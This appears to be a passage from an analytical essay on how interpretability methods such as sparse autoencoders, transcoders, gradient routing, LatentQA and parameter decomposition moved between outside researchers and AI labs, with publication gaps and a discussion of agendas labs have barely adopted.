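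But the idea had already appeared in Anthropic's January 2024 update, in a note titled "Predicting Future Activations". Adly Templeton and three colleagues had trained sparse models to predict an MLP's output from its input. The models produced interpretable features, and the team noted that such models would make circuits much easier to analyse. The team could not yet tell whether the features were better or worse than an SAE's.

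Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge this note and another group's earlier proposal, but say that neither had explored the idea in detail. They also thank Joshua Batson, one of the note's four authors, for the discussion that inspired their work on transcoders.

They added evidence that the method worked and a way to use it. They trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison, they found 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features. They also expressed one feature's influence on a later one as the product of the earlier feature's activation and a fixed connection strength. Anthropic's attribution graphs use the same kind of product.

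Because the connection strength does not depend on the input, it can show what a feature does in general. To test this, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out the meaning of a feature without reading the texts that activated it. Its connections led back to features for surnames, years, opening brackets and semicolons. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations, and the texts confirmed this.

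Anthropic then applied transcoders to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which outsiders could not examine because its weights are private. The idea had gone from the lab to an outside team and back within 14 months.

### Gradient routing

Gradient routing lets a developer decide which part of a network learns from which data. For each training example, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Gradient routing blocks or weakens part of this signal, depending on the example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed the method in *Gradient Routing* in October 2024. The paper's four core contributors were at MATS. The method was nonstandard because lab interpretability teams were then mostly using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study finished models.

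In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the learning signal through only one residual channel in 13 of the model's 20 layers. The channel came to represent California, but also Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not routed those words. They call this effect absorption. It could help a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge but can identify only some of the texts that teach it. If the developer filters out the known texts, the model still learns from the others. With absorption, much of what it learns from the unknown texts ends up in the same part of the network as what it learns from the known ones, and the developer can then delete that part.

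*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) introduced an improved version of the method. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or belonged to its fellows programme, and they credit the earlier paper throughout. The original method blocked gradients at the activations, which also disturbed learning elsewhere in the network. The new one calculates every gradient normally and then sets some of the weights' gradients to zero. It also switches off the part reserved for dangerous knowledge while the model trains on text labelled as safe, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.

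Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they had trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, their model had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data, but general learning was about 6% slower. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of training, compared with 13 million for a model treated with a standard unlearning method. A model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 92 million tokens, so the new method was no more resistant to relearning than strict filtering, and its advantage was that it preserved more general knowledge.

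*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., July 2026) extended gradient routing to models with up to five billion parameters. The researchers gave each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, its own module that a developer could switch on or off. A single training run could then replace training five models on differently filtered data. When the researchers removed half of the labels, their method isolated dangerous knowledge better than filtering did. They did the work at AE Studio, an outside company, and Anthropic provided computing support and two co-authors. Anthropic has taken up gradient routing as research but has not yet applied it to its production models.

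### LatentQA

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) proposed a way to ask questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. Earlier techniques inserted activations into a language model that had not been trained to interpret them. LatentQA trains a model to do this, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. A commercial language model first writes prompts that give the target model some attribute, such as a persona, along with questions and answers about that attribute. The researchers record the target's activations on each prompt, then train a second model to answer the questions from those activations.

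*Activation Oracles* followed LatentQA a year later, in December 2025, and states that it "directly builds on" that work. The version on Anthropic's research blog notes that LatentQA had shown promise in narrow settings, such as describing a model's beliefs about a user. *Activation Oracles* trained models on a wider range of questions and tested them on tasks very different from their training. In May 2026, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders went further by learning to describe activations mostly without labelled answers.

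According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), the standard training recipe still included the outside team's LatentQA dataset, although the paper identifies problems with it. The paper also says that activation oracles are hard to evaluate, because an oracle might use the activations to reconstruct the text the target had been reading and then answer from that text alone. Its answer could be right without revealing anything about what the target was thinking.

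### The gaps in months

The first five rows of the table show how long labs took to publish on an idea after outsiders did. The last two show how long outsiders took to publish after Anthropic did.

| Idea | Earlier publication | Later publication | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAEs for language models | Conjecture, December 2022 | Anthropic, October 2023 | 10 months |
| SAEs for language models | Conjecture, December 2022 | Google DeepMind, April 2024 | 16 months |
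| Circuits from transcoders | Dunefsky and colleagues, June 2024 | Anthropic, March 2025 | 9 months |
| Gradient routing | Cloud and colleagues, October 2024 | Anthropic and its fellows, December 2025 | 14 months |
| LatentQA | Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Anthropic, December 2025 | 12 months |
| Toy models of superposition | Anthropic, September 2022 | Conjecture, December 2022 | 3 months |
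| Basic idea of transcoders | Anthropic, January 2024 | Dunefsky and colleagues, June 2024 | 5 months |

The crosscoder also began at Anthropic. It is a dictionary of features shared by several layers or by two models, and it can show which features one model has and the other lacks. Anthropic's index of interpretability papers includes a February 2025 note on this use.

The table makes outsiders look about three times as fast as labs, partly because the two sides published different kinds of work. Conjecture's report was a set of rough early results, while *Towards Monosemanticity* was a long and polished paper. The outsiders' first full paper on SAEs came out 12 months after *Toy Models*, only one month before Anthropic's.

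The table also leaves out ideas that labs have not taken up. If outsiders published a method in 2023 and a lab adopts it in 2030, the gap will be seven years, but the method has no row yet. An average of these gaps would therefore show only how quickly labs took up the ideas they did adopt, and would probably be too short as a forecast for a new method.

### Why priority is hard to assign

Some of the outsiders had close connections to labs. The transcoder paper's senior author was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, though the paper lists no affiliation for him. His two co-authors were at Yale and Columbia and had funding from AI Safety Support, the Long-Term Future Fund and the US National Science Foundation.

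Researchers also talk to each other before they publish. Trenton Bricken, first author of Anthropic's SAE paper, had commented on Conjecture's report before it came out. By June 2023, he had replicated its experiment on artificial data, according to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Anthropic was therefore using Conjecture's result at least four months before its own paper appeared.

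Researchers also change employers. Alex Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler were at MATS when they published gradient routing and at Anthropic when they published its successor. If they had stayed outside, the successor might have been an outside paper too, and Anthropic might have published nothing on the subject. Hoagy Cunningham was writing for Anthropic's interpretability updates by August 2024, less than a year after his SAE paper. In episode 41 of his podcast AXRP, Filan introduces Sharkey as a researcher at Goodfire, which Anthropic has invested in. Anthropic's interpretability team hired ten people in 2023 and had 17 members by April 2024, so even one recruit could noticeably change what it worked on.

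Most of these ideas also resemble earlier work. Bricken and colleagues cite research that applied dictionary learning to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and to a 12-layer transformer. Cloud and colleagues discuss a method that gives each subject area its own block of weights, which a developer can later disable. Whether Conjecture was first with SAEs, or MATS with gradient routing, depends on how much of the final method an earlier paper must contain to count.

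### What being early achieved

In a comment on Conjecture's post, Sharkey writes that Conjecture's report probably saved Anthropic's superposition agenda "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months", much less than the ten-month gap in the table. People tend to overestimate the importance of their own work, so his low estimate is fairly credible.

It also fits Anthropic's account. Bricken and colleagues had tried several established dictionary learning algorithms and found that they overfitted, meaning they learned chance patterns in the data. They chose SAEs instead because SAEs could handle very large datasets and were similar to the model's own layers, which made them less likely to find features that the model itself could not use. Anthropic might have reached this conclusion without Conjecture, but it would have had less reason to expect such a simple method to work.

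Sharkey says another benefit of publishing quickly was that two teams could develop the method at the same time, with different models and experiments. But he regrets that the rough report suggested a model with 256 dimensions might contain more than 100,000 features, because many readers took the number too seriously despite the warnings around it. He also says the team had set the penalty for active features in a way that made good settings harder to find, and that Logan Smith probably spotted the mistake.

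Outside researchers could not have caused Anthropic's initial interest in transcoders, since Anthropic had proposed the idea to them. They may still have led Anthropic to do its later work sooner by showing that transcoders performed at least as well as SAEs. But Anthropic had already noticed the main advantage, easier circuit analysis, and might have run the same comparison itself. Neither side has published an estimate of the time saved.

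Gradient routing and LatentQA probably made more difference, because later lab papers explicitly build on them. But Anthropic might eventually have found a method similar to gradient routing anyway. Shilov and colleagues cite two other groups that published related methods for localising knowledge in 2025, and Roland and colleagues mention another that appeared while they were developing their own. AI companies already filtered training data and knew that their labels were imperfect, so they had a practical reason to look for such a method.

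The outside work on gradient routing gave Anthropic a paper and gave two researchers experience with an unusual method, which they continued to develop after Anthropic hired them. A funder who counted only the months between publications would miss the benefit of that experience, which may be easier to reproduce than a scientific breakthrough. Reproducing it requires a lab to hire the researchers and let them continue with their method.

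## Agendas that labs have barely taken up

Labs took between nine and 16 months to publish on the outside ideas they adopted. Four other agendas are more than 16 months old, but labs have published little or nothing on them. Parameter decomposition began at Apollo Research and moved to Goodfire. Timaeus works on developmental interpretability, the research organisation Simplex works on computational mechanics, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on heuristic explanations. If labs neglect any nonstandard interpretability research, these four agendas are the most likely examples.

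### Splitting up the weights

SAEs, transcoders and Anthropic's newer methods describe a model's activations. Goodfire compares activations to a model's thoughts and argues that reading thoughts doesn't immediately explain the computations behind them. Those computations depend on the weights, so parameter decomposition is an attempt to divide the weights into separate mechanisms.

Lee Sharkey, who helped start both SAE research and this alternative, gave Filan an example of what SAEs leave unexplained. An SAE's features for Einstein and lederhosen may have similar directions. Sharkey suspects that the network applies some of the same "German" computation to both. If so, finding that computation would explain the similarity.

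Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version of the method in January 2025. They write all of a network's weights as one long list, θ, and look for components of the same length that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

The network should need as few of these components as possible for any one input, and each component should be simple, which the team measures by rank. A rank-one matrix, about the simplest kind, responds to a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output.

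To find the components, a program runs the network on some inputs and estimates how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network again with only the *k* most important components and adjusts them to match the original output. It also penalises components for having high rank or for not adding up to θ.

### An example with five inputs

Braun and colleagues tested this on the small network from Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, which has to store five inputs in two numbers and then recover them:

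x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table with two rows and five columns, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After training, the five columns of W point towards the corners of a regular pentagon.

If each column has a length of 1.2 and only the first input is on, with a value of 1, the two stored numbers are the first column of W. The network compares them with every column and gets 1.44, 0.44, −1.16, −1.16 and 0.44. If each constant in b is −0.44, the final output is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, which is correct. If we set the other four columns to zero, the comparisons give 1.44 and four zeros. The output is still 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the network needs only the first column for this input.

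The best decomposition therefore has five components, each with one column of W and zeros everywhere else. Keeping W whole would also use only one component per input, but that component would not be simple. Splitting W into its ten individual weights would give simple components, but each input would need two of them. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, cannot find the five components because it gives at most two for a matrix with two rows.

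The method found all five. The components it found pointed in almost the same directions as the true columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. In a larger version with 40 inputs and ten stored numbers, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were about 6% too short. Braun and colleagues say that training was very brittle in the five-input case and worked only after a special adjustment.

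### From toy networks to a language model

Each component in this first version takes up as much memory as the whole network, and researchers have to guess *k* in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both problems. They used smaller pieces called subcomponents, each of which is a rank-one part of a single weight matrix. They also trained helper networks to predict how important each subcomponent is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the prediction is *g*, the program multiplies the subcomponent by

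m = g + (1 − g)r

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with *g* = 1 stays intact. One with *g* = 0 may keep any fraction of its strength, or none. Training pushes *g* towards zero but requires the output to stay the same, so a subcomponent should get a low score only if the network can do without it.

On the toy networks above, the lengths were now within about 1% of the correct values. The new version also corrected an earlier result on another toy network, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. The first version had split the output weights into about 100 mechanisms, but the new one found a single large mechanism. The team attributed the earlier result to a badly chosen *k*.

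*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) applied the method to a real language model. The team had found that random deletion was too lenient a test. Like the nodes in a pruned network, subcomponents can cancel each other out, so deleting only one of a pair may change the answer. With thousands of subcomponents, random deletions seldom hit the most damaging combination. The new version therefore adds an adversary, a program that chooses the values of *r* to change the output as much as possible.

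| Version | Date | Largest network its authors decomposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution-based | January 2025 | Toy network with two MLP layers |
| Stochastic | June 2025 | Toy network with three MLP layers |
| Adversarial | April 2026 | Language model with 67 million parameters |

The team decomposed about 28 million of the weights in the four-layer language model, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. This produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model uses an average of 205 for each token. Many have a recognisable role. Some span several attention heads, which matters because SAEs and transcoders have had trouble with attention.

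When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents that their helper network scored as important, the model's average prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. This is a large increase, though replacing the MLPs with transcoders trained in the usual way raised the error more for the same number of active parts. The team's method lost this advantage when both methods were trained on the same objective, but it did better on tests that differed from its training.

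The method still requires a lot of computation. Based on its published dimensions, the helper network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Training it on 13 billion tokens would take roughly twice as much computation as training the original model did. This rough estimate ignores the adversary and several other steps, and a better design could need much less computation. But if the ratio stayed the same for a frontier model, decomposing the model would take more computation than training it.

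### How strict an explanation should be

The adversary is the most important part of the method because without it, an explanation can match the model perfectly and still reveal nothing about how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine creating one component for each training example, chosen to produce the right output on that example. Only one component is active at a time, but the result is just a lookup table. It fails when the adversary switches on components meant for other examples, because they interfere.

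The LessWrong announcement, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, says this casts doubt on most other ways of finding circuits. These include pruning methods like the one OpenAI used on its weight-sparse models, where an Anthropic fellow found circuits that gave the right answers for the wrong reasons. A lab could therefore benefit from the adversarial test even if it never decomposed a model's weights.

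Goodfire's decomposition passes the test only when the adversary's search is short. After 20 steps of searching for harmful deletions, the adversary had changed the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure where 0 means no change. After 160 steps the change was 25, so the predictions bore little relation to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition needs to survive every attack, because an adversary can also combine tiny, random effects from mechanisms the model isn't really using. But they have no satisfactory rule for how much robustness is enough.

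A commenter on the announcement objected that the method looks for parts of the model that are seldom needed, while a deceptive model's reasoning might be active almost all the time. A co-author of the paper replied that the method can find such mechanisms, citing two subcomponents that make an attention head attend to the previous token on nearly every input. It would have trouble separating several constantly active mechanisms in the same layer. Sharkey accepts this limitation, and told Filan that the method may return the original network if that network uses all of its mechanisms on every input.

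Evidence that the subcomponents are useful is also limited. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one by hand and got the model to complete emoticons with the letter "o". But conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the team says it deliberately chose an easy case. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon participant used the same decomposition to train selected parts of the model. Performance improved when the participant switched to training only a single subcomponent labelled as specifically German.

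### Development, beliefs and rare events

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms during training. Its main quantity, the learning coefficient λ, comes from singular learning theory and describes how much room there is around a trained network's weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose error is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, ignoring a logarithmic factor,

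V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

For example, suppose a model has one weight *w* and an allowed error of 0.0001. If the error is w², the weight can lie anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, and λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, it can lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and λ is 1/4. A lower λ means that more weight settings work about equally well, which counts as a simpler solution in the theory. A change in λ during training can therefore be a sign that the network has reorganised.

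Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* by tracking λ while training a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They divided its training into five stages. The model learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and later formed the two kinds of attention head that let it continue a repeated sequence. The result doesn't show that λ would reveal dangerous changes in a frontier model, because the model they trained was very small and the theory strictly describes an idealised form of learning with a great deal of data.

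Computational mechanics starts from the data instead of the network. Suppose a hidden process moves between several states and produces a token at each step. An ideal observer can't see the state, but can keep a probability bⱼ for each one and update it after seeing token x:

new bᵢ ∝ Σⱼ bⱼ × P(produce x and move to i, given j)

If there are three states, the three probabilities add up to 1, so every possible belief is a point in a triangle. For some processes, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales.

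In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process of this kind. They found a linear map from its 64-number activations to the triangle, and the mapped activations formed the fractal. When trained on another process with 36 possible beliefs, a transformer kept some beliefs separate even when they led to the same prediction for the next token. This is impressive because the theory specified the pattern before anyone looked inside the network. The method worked because the researchers had designed the process and knew its hidden states, but nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary language.

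ARC's heuristic explanations are meant to estimate how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has tested. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed the basic rule in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. An estimate starts by assuming that two quantities are unrelated, and changes when someone finds a connection:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The last term, the covariance, is assumed to be zero until there is a reason to think otherwise. For example, a model might do something catastrophic only when two internal conditions hold together, each of which holds on one input in 1,000. With zero covariance, the estimate is one catastrophe per million inputs, which ordinary testing could easily miss. If an explanation of the model shows that the same feature causes both conditions, the estimate rises to one in 1,000.

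In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways of estimating the risk of a rare output in small transformers with one, two or four layers. The outputs had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Extrapolating from the model's activations, which is closer to ARC's approach, worked better than random testing, but searching for inputs likely to produce the rare output worked better still.

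### What missing lab papers can show

No survey mentioned so far counts each lab's papers on these four agendas. For parameter decomposition, the best evidence is the related work section of Bushnaq and colleagues' paper. As earlier research on their kind of decomposition, it lists the team's own two methods and one study by others, who applied the stochastic version to parts of a larger model. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) also describes a related method that reconstructs gradients instead of weights. A lab could have published on parameter decomposition since April 2026, or could be using it privately.

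Suppose no lab has published on any of the four agendas. How strongly this counts against the idea that labs start late and then catch up depends partly on the date from which we measure the delay.

| Agenda | Early publication | Age in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heuristic explanations | November 2022 | 47 months |
| Developmental interpretability | 2023 | About three years |
| Computational mechanics | May 2024 | 29 months |
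| Parameter decomposition | January 2025 | 21 months |

By these dates, all four agendas have gone longer without much uptake than any outside idea that labs are known to have adopted. This is some evidence that lag isn't the explanation, but the comparison includes only ideas that labs did adopt, and some useful ideas may take four years to be adopted.

The starting date for parameter decomposition is also debatable. The delay for SAEs starts with Conjecture's first SAE report, which relied mainly on artificial data, so applying the same standard favours starting with the first version of parameter decomposition, in January 2025. But an engineer could apply SAEs to a small language model almost immediately, while that first version needed too much compute and was too unstable to use on one. Counting from the language-model result of April 2026, the method is only six months old, and its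 absence from lab papers is almost no evidence of neglect.

The heuristic explanations agenda is almost four years old, but ARC is still looking for a general method that would work on large models. A lab could join the search, but there is no finished tool to adopt. The agenda's absence from labs is therefore better evidence that they avoid long theoretical projects than that they ignore working methods.

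The definition matters most for developmental interpretability. In March 2022, Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* examined snapshots of 34 language models during training and found an abrupt change in how they used earlier text. If any study of training counts, Anthropic was doing this work before Timaeus existed. Timaeus's founders used a narrower definition that depends on singular learning theory. Anthropic's paper doesn't meet that definition, and under it the agenda remains a plausible case of neglect.

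### Neglect or reasoned rejection

A lab that studies a method and concludes that its time is better spent elsewhere has not neglected it, even if the conclusion is wrong. To show that this happened, we would need evidence that the lab examined the method and an applicable reason for not pursuing it, but labs seldom publish either.

Anthropic's researchers have at least taken parameter decomposition seriously enough to discuss it at length. Bushnaq and colleagues thank Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, for "extended written correspondence" about how subcomponents interact, and Joshua Batson and Emmanuel Ameisen, who work on interpretability at Anthropic, for detailed technical discussion. Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire. Its researchers may have decided against working on the method, or they may be content to let Goodfire continue the work.

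Google DeepMind comes closest to stating a reason. It wants complex methods, including those from singular learning theory, to demonstrably work on an important task before it takes them up. This is a fair demand of developmental interpretability, whose founders expected in 2023 that it would produce concrete alignment techniques within two years. The lab was still asking for a demonstration in December 2025.

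But the lab's position is a general rule, and it doesn't show that anyone at Google DeepMind had tried to estimate λ on one of its models and found it useless. The rule can also delay a good method indefinitely, because outsiders can't test the method on a frontier model without a lab's help. A lab that applied the rule this way would have a reason for its decision but could still leave valuable research undone.

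No lab has given a comparable reason for barely taking up computational mechanics or heuristic explanations. A possible reason in the case of heuristic explanations is that ARC's director gives less than even odds that a central assumption of the agenda is true. A lab that has to check its next model within months could reasonably leave that research to a nonprofit, though it would be harder to justify nobody in the field pursuing it.

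### Do these agendas deserve more effort?

Critics can point out that all four agendas have had their clearest successes on small models or artificial problems. In both direct comparisons above, a less ambitious method did better. Fine-tuning had fewer side effects than editing a subcomponent, and searching for rare outputs worked better than extrapolating from activations. AI is also advancing quickly, so a theory that needs another decade may come too late to inform the most important decisions.

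Defenders reply that today's practical methods leave important questions unanswered. A linear probe, for instance, can't show what algorithm the model is running. A theory of training might let developers see a dangerous tendency forming before the model can hide it. ARC's approach might estimate the risk of a disaster too rare to appear in any test. New methods also usually compare poorly with mature ones. In 15 months, only a handful of people took parameter decomposition from a network with five inputs to a language model.

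The defenders are more convincing when they argue for small investments. A lab with 20 or 30 interpretability researchers could assign two of them to an unusual agenda without endangering its other work, and would learn whether a method fails on larger models for a fundamental reason or only because nobody has done the engineering. But the critics are more convincing when they argue against moving most of a team, because none of the four agendas has yet solved a safety problem that simpler methods could not.

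Parameter decomposition is the most obvious place to start because its code is open and the next experiment is clear. Its developers call it "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", although they also expect it to need further improvements. A lab could decompose a model with about a billion parameters, then test the resulting circuits and those from transcoders with the same adversarial deletions. It could use less compute by restricting the text to one subject, such as biology or deception, as Bushnaq and colleagues suggest. If the method took more compute than training the model and its circuits were no more reliable than those from transcoders, the lab would have a good reason to leave it to others.
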